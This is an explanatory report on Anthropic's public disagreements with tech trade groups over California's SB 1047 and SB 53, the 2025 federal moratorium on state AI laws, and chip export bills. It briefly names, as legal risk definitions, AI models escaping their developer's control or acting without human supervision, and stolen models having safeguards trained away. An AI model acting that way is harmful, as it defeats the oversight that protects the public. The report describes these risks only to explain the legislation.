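# Anthropic's public breaks with technology trade groups over frontier AI legislation

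## Which trade groups and bills are involved, and was Anthropic a member?

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that develops and sells access to large AI models called Claude. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, left OpenAI in December 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues after disagreeing with OpenAI's leadership over how to build AI. They started Anthropic four weeks later, according to AFP's *Five things to know about Anthropic* (2026). The company presents itself as a safety organisation as well as a business. Amodei wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that AI should be "a force for human progress, not peril".

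Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic publicly disagreed with the technology industry's main trade groups, which companies fund to lobby and speak for their industry, on several pieces of legislation. Three of the disputes concerned US states' regulation of AI, especially of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. SB 1047, a California safety bill, passed the legislature in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025, Congress considered a provision of the federal budget bill, usually known as the moratorium, that would have barred or penalised state regulation of AI. Later that year, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower California bill about transparency. A fourth dispute, over exports of advanced chips, ended with Anthropic leaving one of the groups in September 2026.

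### The five groups

TechNet calls itself a bipartisan network of technology chief executives and senior executives. It had more than 100 member companies in March 2026, when it joined three other groups in a court brief under the name Industry Trade Associations (2026). Members help fund it. Amazon gave at least $10,000 in 2022, according to *Amazon's DC Influence Operation* (2023), a report by Tech Oversight, a campaign group hostile to the largest technology firms. TechNet has an Executive Council, and its *Member Announcements* include the appointment of Zoom's chief operating officer, Aparna Bawa, as chair. The group lobbies in state capitals as well as in Washington, which is why it was involved in both California disputes.

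The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is much older, dating its founding to 1972. It says it promotes policies in the collective interest of its members' industries. Besides lobbying, it brings and joins lawsuits against laws it considers unconstitutional or harmful to innovation, and it runs a research centre and a state policy unit. CCIA's *Board of Directors & Executives* lists board members from Google, Amazon, Apple and the satellite company EchoStar.

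Chamber of Progress is the youngest of the five. Adam Kovacevich, a former head of policy at Google, launched it in March 2021 as a centre-left coalition, with Amazon, Google, Facebook, Twitter and Uber among the first corporate partners, according to Axios' *Google alum launches new progressive tech coalition* (2021). Those partners fund the group. Dayen (2025) put its revenue at $29.9 million in 2022 and $8.6 million in 2023 in *Progressive Tech Group Asks Trump to Block AI Copyright Cases*, and listed the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and the chipmaker Nvidia among its current backers.

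The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) represents makers and sellers of consumer electronics, along with many software and internet companies. Its funding comes from members' dues and from CES, the annual Las Vegas trade show it owns. An executive board drawn largely from member companies oversees the association.

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) works mainly on federal and international policy. Mike Flynn, a senior vice president at ITI, told a Senate committee that the group represented 80 companies, including chipmakers, cloud providers and leading AI laboratories (Flynn, 2026, *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*). ITI presents its positions as the consensus of its members.

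### Why companies lobby through groups, and whom a group speaks for

Companies join trade groups partly to save money. Few can follow bills in fifty state legislatures on their own, but a shared staff can do it for all of them. A letter on behalf of a hundred employers also carries more weight with a legislator than one from a single firm with an obvious stake in the bill. And a group can take the blame for an unpopular position. Tech Oversight quotes Wired magazine's description of TechNet as a "political shield" for its members. It also counts nearly 600 groups that Amazon supported in 2022, many of which echoed Amazon's arguments while appearing independent. Tech Oversight campaigns against these companies and picks its examples accordingly, but industry lobbyists are unlikely to deny that members pay partly for this protection.

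Anthropic has its own lobbyists, so it can contradict a trade group without losing access to lawmakers. It spent $3.1 million on federal lobbying in its own name in 2025 and more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). That was more than OpenAI spent, but less than the largest technology companies did.

A trade group's position is not necessarily shared by every member, and the five groups differ in how far they claim to speak for all their members. ITI appeals to consensus, which still leaves room for a minority to disagree. At the other extreme, Chamber of Progress disclaims speaking for any individual partner. Its corporate partners "do not have a vote on or veto over our positions", according to the standing notice at the end of its *AI Copyright Comment Period Closes at USCO*. The group used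 the same wording in its National Law Review profile, *Chamber of Progress*.

Taken literally, that notice means that no company can be held to what Chamber of Progress says about a bill. But partners without a vote can still influence the group in other ways, such as by ceasing to pay it. Dayen argues that Google appears to be a driving force in the organisation, citing Kovacevich's career, other former Google colleagues on the staff and board, and leaked emails that show continuing coordination between the two.

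Because trade groups take positions on so many issues, membership by itself is also poor evidence of what a company thinks about a particular bill. In the five weeks from mid-May to mid-June 2024, TechNet issued letters, comments or statements on data privacy, the legal immunity of online platforms, AI standards and the treatment of undocumented immigrants who came to the US as children. Hardly any member can have cared about all of these. Companies join for the two or three issues that matter to them and tolerate the rest.

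### Anthropic's membership record

The clearest case is TechNet, which announced Anthropic as a new member on June 6, 2024, alongside the payments company Block, the pet-care marketplace Rover and the venture fund SV Angel. TechNet's president, Linda Moore, said in the press release that she looked forward to working with the four on policies to help the US win "the next era of innovation".

SB 1047 was already before the California legislature when Anthropic's TechNet membership was announced. Some weeks later, in July, Anthropic sent a letter asking for changes to the bill, and in August it judged the amended text more favourably. TechNet opposed the bill, so Anthropic was dissenting as a very new member. OpenAI, which had joined a few months before Anthropic in an announcement dated January 24 (TechNet 2024), also opposed the bill.

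The June 2024 announcement establishes only when Anthropic joined TechNet. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 in September 2025 was dissent within TechNet only if the company was still a member fifteen months later. It probably was, since companies seldom leave such groups quickly or quietly.

Anthropic gave up its ITI membership over the group's campaign against three bills on chip exports, according to Axios' *Scoop*, published on September 8, 2026. An ITI spokesperson confirmed the departure. The date Anthropic joined is not established, but it was a member by June 11, 2026, if a footnote in Flynn's testimony is accurate. Flynn told senators that day that "ITI member companies" had launched programmes to let critical infrastructure firms and software makers use advanced models against hackers, and his footnote gives Anthropic's Project Glasswing as an example, along with a similar programme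 at OpenAI.

There is little evidence of whether Anthropic was already an ITI member earlier in 2026. When ITI wrote to the Pentagon in March about its treatment of Anthropic, Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026) gave Nvidia, Amazon, Apple and OpenAI as examples of ITI's members and described Amazon and Nvidia as Anthropic's backers. A reporter who knew that Anthropic was a member would have had good reason to mention it, but a list of four members out of about 80 cannot prove that it wasn't one. The joining date matters because ITI supported the moratorium in 2025, so Anthropic's opposition to that measure was dissent within ITI only if it had already joined.

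The available sources do not show that Anthropic was a member of CCIA, Chamber of Progress or CTA. Dayen's partial list of Chamber of Progress's partners does not include Anthropic. CCIA and Chamber of Progress each signed an amicus brief, which people outside a case file to inform the judge's decision, supporting Anthropic in its 2026 lawsuit against the Pentagon. CCIA signed the March brief with TechNet, ITI and the Software & Information Industry Association. Chamber of Progress signed a later one with civil-liberties organisations, FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026). In both briefs, the trade groups referred the judge to their public lists of members or partners but did not say whether Anthropic was on them.

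A trade group's support for a company also doesn't imply that the company is a member. Chamber of Progress had already sided with Anthropic in a copyright case in 2024, when, according to Dayen, it led an amicus brief with another trade group, NetChoice. AI developers' interests largely coincide on copyright, and Anthropic has been willing to work with other developers on it. AI Progress, a coalition devoted to copyright, listed Anthropic as a member alongside Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in its advice to the White House, *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). So Anthropic had no general objection to joint lobbying, and its disagreements with the trade groups were over particular bills.

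### Legislative terms

Companies and associations state their views on a California bill in letters to its author and to the committees that hear it. Committee staff list the supporters and opponents in a published analysis, which legislators read before they vote. Besides plain support or opposition, the letters commonly take one of two conditional positions. "Support if amended" means the writer will back the bill once its author makes stated changes. "Oppose unless amended" means the writer opposes the bill now but will drop the opposition if the author makes the changes.

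"Support if amended" and "oppose unless amended" letters can ask for identical amendments, but they differ in what the writer does if the bill's author refuses. They also promise different things in return for the changes. A company that takes the first position promises to back the bill publicly, while one that takes the second promises only to stop objecting, and may be content for the bill to die. Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 took the "support if amended" position, which committed the company to more than neutrality if the author accepted its requests. How far it honoured that commitment is part of the dispute about its role.

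Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides state law on the same subject, which is called preemption. Congress can specify how much state law to displace. It can set a federal minimum and let states go further, set a single national standard that states can't add to, or forbid state laws without putting a federal rule in their place. The 2025 moratorium, initially proposed for ten years, would have done roughly the last of these.

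Trade groups have wanted national standards since long before frontier AI was an issue, because one rule is cheaper to follow than fifty. Four days after it welcomed Anthropic, TechNet signed a coalition letter asking Congress for "a single, uniform national privacy standard". Trade groups later applied the same reasoning to AI. Critics answer that where Congress has passed no rules of its own, a ban on state laws leaves no rules at all. A company can accept the case for a national standard and still oppose such a ban, so opposing the moratorium does not by itself mean opposing preemption.

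### Three kinds of break

Reporters describe Anthropic as "breaking" with the industry in quite different situations. The mildest is when the company disagrees with a group it doesn't belong to, which may annoy the group but doesn't cause it to lose anything.

Dissent by a member is more awkward for both sides. The group can no longer claim to speak for all its members, and the dissenter keeps paying for lobbying it disagrees with. In the summer of 2024, Anthropic's dues helped fund an organisation that was trying to defeat SB 1047 while the company itself was negotiating to improve the bill. Leaving ends that contradiction, but the member loses whatever influence it had inside the group and the group's help on other subjects.

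The four disputes fall into these categories as follows.

| Bill and date | Trade groups | Anthropic | Outcome | Kind of break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | TechNet, CCIA and Chamber of Progress opposed | Support if amended; later judged that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Legislature passed it; Newsom vetoed it | Dissent within TechNet; from outside towards the other two |
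| Moratorium on state AI laws, Congress, 2025 | ITI and CTA supported | Opposed | Senate removed it, 99–1 | From outside towards CTA; uncertain for ITI |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | TechNet, Chamber of Progress and CTA among the opponents | Endorsed | Newsom signed it | Probably dissent within TechNet; from outside towards the others |
| Three chip export bills, Congress, 2026 | ITI opposed | Supported | In the Senate's defence bill, awaiting a floor vote in September 2026 | Exit from ITI |

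"From outside" in the table rests on the absence of any evidence of membership, which is weaker than proof that Anthropic never belonged.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations* names ITI and CTA as supporters of the moratorium, along with Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz. Anthropic opposed the measure publicly, and Albergotti reported in *Sources*, for the news site Semafor, that the company had also been lobbying Congress privately to oppose it.

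The chip bills differ somewhat from the rest because they concern who may buy American hardware and would place no duties on AI model developers. The table includes them because they led to the only documented exit from a trade group, and because Anthropic had, by contrast, stayed in TechNet, at least at first, during a fight over a bill aimed directly at companies like itself.

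## What did Anthropic ask for on SB 1047, and what did it get?

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The state Senate passed it 32–1 in May, and most of the dispute took place in the Assembly over the summer. In July, Anthropic asked an Assembly committee for extensive changes. Wiener agreed to some of them in mid-August, and six days later Anthropic told Governor Newsom that the bill was probably worth having. The trade groups opposed the bill before and after the changes.

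### The bill before August

SB 1047 would have applied to very few models. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's (2024) analysis for a June 18 hearing, a new model was covered only if its training took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million of computing at market prices. The most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of that computing power, so Wiener was writing the bill for models that did not exist yet. The bill would also have covered companies that fine-tuned (further trained) someone else's covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 calculations.

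SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft and misuse, make sure they could shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to specify tests and give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of a "critical harm". That term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from an AI model's own criminal conduct; and other harms of similar gravity. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. They would also have had to report safety incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours and certify their compliance every year under penalty of perjury.

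A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have received the protocols and certifications and issued guidance. It would also have accredited the outside auditors whose approval developers would have needed from 2028. From 2027, it could have changed the computing threshold but not the $100 million threshold.

California's Attorney General could sue for up to 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model that cost $100 million. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order a shutdown or the deletion of the model. The committee noted that those orders required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but mentioned no such condition for the fines. A developer could therefore be fined for an inadequate protocol before its model had hurt anyone. Anthropic objected most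 to this pre-harm enforcement.

Other provisions had less to do with how developers manage risk. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, a requirement known in banking as "know your customer". Developers and cloud companies would have had to publish uniform prices. The bill also included whistleblower protections and plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers.

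The committee thought the requirements "not onerous", partly because developers already claimed to carry out similar risk assessments voluntarily.

### The trade groups' case

The committee's list of opponents included TechNet, which Anthropic had just joined, along with CCIA, CTA and Chamber of Progress. Much of the industry's case came from a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce, the state's general business lobby, whose letters CCIA published on its website.

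The groups' broadest objection was that Wiener's bill regulated the wrong thing. In a March 11 letter, Chamber of Progress (2024) complained that the bill regulated model developers and ignored the people who misuse models. It called the dangers "speculative fiction" with no basis in reality. The California Chamber's coalition argued more mildly that the state should regulate high-risk uses of AI and leave the underlying technology alone. It also wanted liability to fall on the user who intended the harm, arguing that a developer could not foresee or block every misuse.

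Another complaint was that early versions of the bill required developers to determine that a model was safe before training it, when nobody could know what it would be able to do. The coalition called this a "catch-22" because developers had to train a model to test it, but needed the test results before they were allowed to train it. The criticism was fair, and the committee accepted it. In June it removed the procedure, an exemption for models that developers certified as harmless.

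The groups also argued that AI safety was a federal responsibility. On March 26, the California Chamber (CalChamber, 2024) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that SB 1047 would make already fragmented rules more confusing. In August, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argued in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) that the bill was premature and would duplicate federal efforts.

Finally, Chamber of Progress argued that the March version would entrench the largest companies, because it treated models built on existing ones more leniently than models that a newcomer trained from scratch. The $100 million threshold spared most startups any direct duties, so the argument for protecting them came to depend largely on open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. If liability made large developers stop releasing such models, small firms that build on them would lose out.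 The AI Alliance, a coalition launched by IBM and Meta, gave this as a reason for supporting a veto.

### Anthropic's letter of July 23

Anthropic (2024) set out its requests in a seven-page letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, the last committee to consider the bill before it reached the full Assembly. Hank Dempsey, Anthropic's state and local policy lead, signed the letter. Under the heading "Support if amended", he wrote that Anthropic did not support the bill in its current form but would if Wiener made every change on the list. If Wiener made only some of them, Anthropic "may or may not support the bill".

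Dempsey wanted to keep what he called the bill's safety core, which was that frontier developers should have a safety protocol, be honest with the public about it, and have an incentive to make it work. Anthropic already had a similar plan, its Responsible Scaling Policy, and had applied it to two product launches. It considered such a plan a reasonable burden for any company that could spend $100 million training a model.

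Anthropic rejected the idea that the state should judge the quality of a protocol in advance. Dempsey argued that AI safety had few established best practices, so officials might require measures that were useless or even harmful. Anthropic's leaders had spent months on the Responsible Scaling Policy, he said, and the first attempt to apply it still revealed many ambiguities. He considered a new agency with no experience building frontier models unlikely to do better.

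Anthropic proposed to rely on deterrence instead. Under the original bill, the state could have sued a developer before any harm occurred if its protocol fell short of the required standard. Under Anthropic's plan, the developer would publish a protocol of its own design, and the state would check only that it existed, that the company followed it and that the company's public statements about it were true. Criminals might then use the developer's model to attack a port's computer systems and cause $600 million of damage. The developer would share liability if a court found that its protocol had fallen below best practice in a way that contributed materially to the damage. The state could still step in earlier if a catastrophe was imminent.

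Dempsey argued that AI developers should be treated differently from a laptop manufacturer, which isn't liable when a terrorist uses one of its laptops to plan an attack. He said a manufacturer can't realistically stop a laptop from helping a terrorist, but a developer can train a model to refuse. Developers therefore have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps to prevent it.

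The weakness of deterrence is that the lawsuit comes after the catastrophe. The Assembly committee's June analysis quoted a warning from the Center for New American Security, a think tank, that regulation would almost certainly come too late if governments waited for concrete harm. Damages can also deter a company only up to the amount it can pay, which may be far less than the cost of a biological attack. Anthropic's best reply is that a bad rule enforced early doesn't prevent catastrophes either. That argument is strongest when nobody knows which precautions work, as was largely true in 2024, and it gets weaker as the field matures.

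Anthropic and the trade groups both objected to criminal penalties, vague standards, "know your customer" duties and fixing the details of testing before a model existed. But they disagreed on liability, which was central to Anthropic's plan. The coalition did not want developers to be responsible for other people's misuse, while Anthropic wanted a law that made developers share that responsibility. Anthropic also took the risk of catastrophe seriously, whereas Chamber of Progress dismissed it.

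### What Wiener changed

The Appropriations Committee approved the bill 11–3 on August 15, and the Assembly amended it on August 19 and 22, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The table compares Anthropic's requests with the version sent to Newsom, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

| Anthropic's request | Final bill | Result |
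|---|---|---|
| Before any harm, enforce only against missing or ignored protocols, false statements about them, and imminent catastrophic risks | Large fines on developers only after harm or an imminent threat; court orders possible for any violation | Partly adopted |
| Let developers decide what their protocols contain | "Reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance", but the bill still listed nine required elements | Partly adopted |
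| Make the protocol's quality a factor in whether a developer took reasonable care | A relevant but not conclusive factor | Adopted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | No Division; some of its powers moved to the state's Government Operations Agency | Adopted |
| Allow the agency to raise the computing threshold, so that fewer models are covered | The agency could raise or lower it, but not the $100 million threshold | Partly adopted |
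| Drop uniform pricing | No pricing rules | Adopted |
| Drop customer checks by cloud providers | Checks stayed | Refused |
| Protect whistleblowers only if they report false statements or breaches of a protocol | Also protected reports of unreasonable risk from any AI model | Refused |
| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Rules still applied, but contractors' staff could use the developer's reporting system | Partly adopted |
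| Expect less precise and reproducible test plans | Detailed test records due before release instead of before training | Partly adopted |
| Make clear that outsiders may test a model before the developer has assessed it | Exemption for "reasonable evaluation" | Adopted |
| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | No perjury provision | Adopted |
| Exclude military and intelligence operations from "critical harm", and delete the catch-all category | Neither change | Refused |
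| Publish a redacted protocol and keep a copy for five years, instead of filing it with the Division | Publication, plus a copy to the Attorney General and longer retention | Partly adopted |
| Count a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | A $10 million threshold, alongside the computing threshold | Partly adopted |
| Replace deletion of a model as a remedy with secure storage | No mention of either | Partly adopted |
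| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | 72 hours | Refused |

Wiener adopted five of the seventeen requests, partly adopted eight and refused four. Anthropic did best on the ones it cared about most. The amended bill no longer included the Division or large fines on developers for violations that caused neither harm nor imminent danger. Three of the four requests he refused, on customer checks, whistleblowers and the reporting deadline, were ones Anthropic considered secondary.

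The final bill was softer on fines than Anthropic's proposal in one respect. A developer that never published a protocol would have faced no percentage fine unless the failure caused harm or an imminent threat. Otherwise, the Attorney General would have had to seek a court order. Anthropic had listed failure to publish among the few violations the state should be able to act against before any harm occurred.

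Some of the partial changes could also have mattered a lot. If a developer spent $1 billion on computing for a model, Anthropic's 10% rule would have let another company spend up to $100 million on fine-tuning it without becoming responsible for the result. Under the final bill, that company could have become responsible after spending $10 million.

### How much of this was Anthropic's doing?

The timing suggests that Anthropic had considerable influence on the amendments, which Wiener said addressed the "core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry". Pluribus News reported that he had acted on feedback from AI experts, including Anthropic.

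But other critics wanted many of the same changes. A summary of the industry coalition's position by SIIA, the software industry's association, shows that the coalition had objected to criminal liability since at least the spring. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin attributed the removal of uniform pricing to feedback from startups and larger companies. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, so he knew the negotiations from the sponsors' side. He presented the new $10 million threshold for fine-tuning as a protection for open-source developers, and he wrote that the amendments dropped the Frontier Model Division because stakeholders feared too much bureaucracy. According to Maginative's *California's AI Regulation Bill Heads to Assembly Vote After Major Amendments*, the changes were meant to ease the concerns of OpenAI, Google and Meta in particular,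 and some of Anthropic's feedback also shaped the text.

Wiener had also planned to revise parts of the bill before Anthropic wrote. In June he promised the Assembly privacy committee that he would restructure the enforcement provisions and develop the rules for the Board of Frontier Models, which was to supervise the Division. (The Board survived the August amendments and grew from five members to nine.)

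Even Anthropic's most characteristic request, that the quality of a developer's protocol count in court, had a precedent in the June version of the bill. That version required the Frontier Model Division to draft model jury instructions, taking into account how rigorous a developer's protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of similar companies. The final bill put very similar factors into the law itself. Anthropic's letter probably helped move them from optional jury instructions to a central place in the bill, but Wiener and the sponsors had already thought of them.

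Anthropic was one of several causes of the amendments. Its distinctive contribution was to connect them by arguing that if the state stopped judging protocols in advance, it would no longer need the Division, and liability could give developers the incentive to be safe. Anthropic, a safety-minded developer, was also offering support in return for changes, which the groups that opposed the bill outright could not do. It is impossible to tell how many of the amendments Wiener would have made without the letter.

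### Did Anthropic weaken the bill?

Journalist Maxwell Zeff (2024) judged that the amendments weakened the bill. In his TechCrunch article, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, whose full headline also credited Anthropic's advice, he reported that the amended bill gave the state less power over AI labs. Calvin, a safety advocate who would have had good reason to protest if the bill had lost its purpose, defended the amendments as clarifications that answered reasonable concerns.

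Zeff was right about enforcement. A regulator that can fine a company for a poor protocol can change the company's behaviour before an accident, and SB 1047 lost most of that power. "Reasonable care" is also an easier standard to meet than "reasonable assurance", since it concerns the developer's effort more than the result. Anthropic had explicitly asked for the enforcement change and had built its own proposal around reasonable care.

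The bill became stronger in other ways. Developers would have had to publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions, where previously they would have sent them to the Division. Rules for auditors became binding. The first audits were due in 2026, two years earlier than in the June version, though that change may have come before the August amendments. The Attorney General could still seek a court order before anyone was hurt. Calvin pointed out that California judges grant such orders only when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury, which is a high bar, but one a dangerous model might well meet.

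The amendments moved power from a specialised regulator to the courts, auditors and the public. Whether this made California less safe depends on whether the Division would have attracted capable staff or written clumsy rules, as Anthropic feared. The suspicion that Anthropic was protecting its own business is a separate question, because a self-interested proposal can still improve a bill.

### The letter of August 21

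Amodei himself signed the company's next letter, addressed to Newsom, a week before the Assembly voted. Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as halfway between the original and the company's own proposal. It considered the bill "substantially improved", to the point where "its benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that "we are not certain of this".

Amodei saw three benefits in SB 1047. It would require developers to adopt safety protocols and be honest about them, at a time when some had none and others were vague about theirs. Liability would depend partly on the quality of a developer's protocol, which would give companies a reason to make it effective. The possibility of liability would also push developers to invest in the science of reducing risk. Amodei thought the bill "likely presents a feasible compliance burden for companies like ours", and said Anthropic was much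 less worried than before that it would harm innovation.

Amodei's main remaining worry was that enforcement before any harm occurred might return through the bill's auditing rules. The Government Operations Agency would write binding rules for auditors, who would check compliance with the whole bill, including its duty of reasonable care. This might recreate something like the Frontier Model Division's control over protocols. Amodei did not expect this to happen, but found the wording ambiguous. He was also uneasy about the Attorney General's power to seek court orders, and repeated the complaints about customer checks, incident deadlines and whistleblowers. He thought all these burdens would probably be manageable if the state used its powers sensibly.

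Amodei also answered the trade groups' argument that AI safety was a federal responsibility. He agreed that the federal government might in theory be best placed to handle national security risks, but he doubted that Congress would act in time, because he expected serious misuse to become possible in perhaps one to three years.

In the letter, Amodei gave Newsom a list of pros and cons to inform his decision, and principles that would apply "regardless of whether or not SB 1047 is adopted", but did not ask him to sign the bill. He blamed some of the opposition on the bill's supporters, who he said had neglected its unnecessary burdens until late in the process. This was consistent with the July letter, in which Anthropic had promised support only if Wiener accepted every amendment. Wiener had not, so Anthropic was not committed to supporting the bill, and it gave a favourable assessment without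 an endorsement.

### A break or a middle position?

In July, Anthropic's position fell between those of the bill's supporters and the trade groups, and on many details it was closer to the trade groups. Nearly all the changes it requested would have reduced the bill's requirements for developers. BSA, a trade group for software companies, had filed its objections as "oppose unless amended" by June. Anthropic filed as "support if amended", as had two civil-liberties groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy.

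By late August the amendments were settled, but the groups still opposed the bill. On August 28, the day of the Assembly vote, Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) announced a joint letter with NetChoice, TechFreedom and five other organisations. They called the bill "fundamentally flawed and mistargeted" even with the changes, according to Axios' *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic differ on California’s AI safety bill*. In the letter, reproduced in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, they also complained that legislators had reduced CalCompute to a feasibility study. Chamber of Progress had praised CalCompute in March, so it thought the amendments had made the bill worse on at least one point.

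Two days later, SIIA and CTA (2024) also wrote to Newsom asking for a veto, citing several Californian members of Congress who were worried about startups and scientific research. On September 6, CalChamber (2024) asked for a veto on behalf of its coalition. It still said the bill demanded "unrealistic guarantees", although the amendments had replaced the requirement for assurance with one for reasonable care. It also called the "know your customer" rules "industry-killing".

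Anthropic had predicted in July that its amendments would broaden support, because it thought most of the opposition came from provisions outside the bill's core safety measures. The groups' letters are evidence against that theory, though not conclusive. Anthropic had asked Wiener to remove the customer checks that CalChamber denounced, among other things. But the groups also opposed liability for misuse, which Anthropic's version would have kept, and the requirement that developers be able to shut models down, which Anthropic had not asked to remove. Chamber of Progress also seems unlikely to have supported any bill based on dangers it regarded as fiction.

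Anthropic's August letter to Newsom broke cautiously with the trade groups. They had told him that SB 1047 would do more harm than good, and Anthropic, a member of one of the groups, told him that the opposite was likely. Because Amodei hedged and never asked him to sign the bill, Newsom could reject it without refusing a request from Anthropic.

### The veto

The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on August 28. The Senate accepted the amendments 30–9 the next day, and the bill reached Newsom on September 9, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. He vetoed it on September 29.

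In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected chiefly to the thresholds. He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for important decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions if a large model performed them. He wanted regulation to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

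The Assembly committee had already conceded in June that a model trained with 10^25 calculations might one day cause a critical harm, and that models at 10^26 might turn out to be harmless, so it gave the state power to adjust the computing threshold from 2027. But only the legislature could lower the $100 million threshold, so a dangerous model that cost less to train would have escaped the law. The possibility that small models are dangerous is a better reason to extend a law to them than to leave large ones without rules.

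In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi, a commentator sympathetic to the bill, made a different criticism of Newsom's preference for regulating uses. He argued that once developers have built dangerous systems, the state has no way to enforce limits on what people do with them, let alone on what the systems themselves do. Anthropic had a similar reason for placing a duty on developers, who can act before a model reaches anyone.

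None of Newsom's stated reasons for the veto matched Anthropic's remaining complaints. He did not mention customer checks, court orders, whistleblowers or the 72-hour deadline. There is therefore no sign that a few more of Anthropic's amendments would have saved the bill. His argument about high-risk settings was much closer to the trade groups' view that the state should regulate applications. This doesn't prove that the groups persuaded him, especially as prominent California Democrats also opposed the bill. Eight of the state's Democratic members of Congress had written in August that they would support a veto.

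Newsom did reject two of the industry's other arguments. He disagreed that there was no problem to solve, and he thought California might well need to act alone if Congress did nothing. He wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public. He committed to working with legislators and outside experts on another approach. In a statement released by Wiener's office, Calvin called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble with the public's safety" and promised to keep campaigning for AI safety legislation in California.

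## Did Anthropic's endorsement help SB 53 become law?

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, three weeks before Governor Newsom signed it. By then Wiener had finished amending the bill, and every committee to vote on it had approved it by a wide margin. The endorsement may have made it easier for Newsom to sign, but the bill would probably have become law without it. Anthropic had a better chance to influence the bill's contents through the technical assistance it gave Wiener's office.

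### What the law requires

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations, the same computing threshold as SB 1047. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Five Bay Area companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI) met both thresholds in 2025, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

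SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September 11 hearing, lists ten subjects the framework must address. They include how the company decides that a model is dangerous, whether outsiders assess it, and how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The developer must describe its approach to each, but the law sets no minimum standard for those approaches.

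The framework concerns "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

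Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model. The report covers basic facts such as the release date and intended uses, and large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

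Frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, and 24 hours to alert the appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow, so a developer has to report the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury. There is good reason to want a report before anyone is hurt. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told San Francisco Public Press that someone with full control of a stolen model could train away its safeguards.

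The law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. They may go to the Attorney General, among others, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is violating SB 53 or that its work poses a substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* criticised the law for excluding contractors and most staff, and for usually protecting people only after harm has occurred. The law does exclude those workers, but an employee it covers who has reasonable cause to believe that there is such a danger can report it before anyone is injured.

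Only the Attorney General can enforce the disclosure rules, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). Violations include failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making misleading statements and failing to follow one's own framework. The state can act against any of these violations before a model has hurt anyone.

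### What Wiener dropped, and what he took from the experts

In SB 53, Wiener dropped SB 1047's requirements that developers take reasonable care, be able to shut their models down and hold back models that posed an unreasonable risk. He also dropped mandatory audits, customer checks by cloud companies and the Board of Frontier Models. SB 53 creates no liability for harm that AI systems cause, according to *What They Are Saying*, a press release from Wiener's office. Its fines are much smaller than those in SB 1047, which rose with the cost of training the model.

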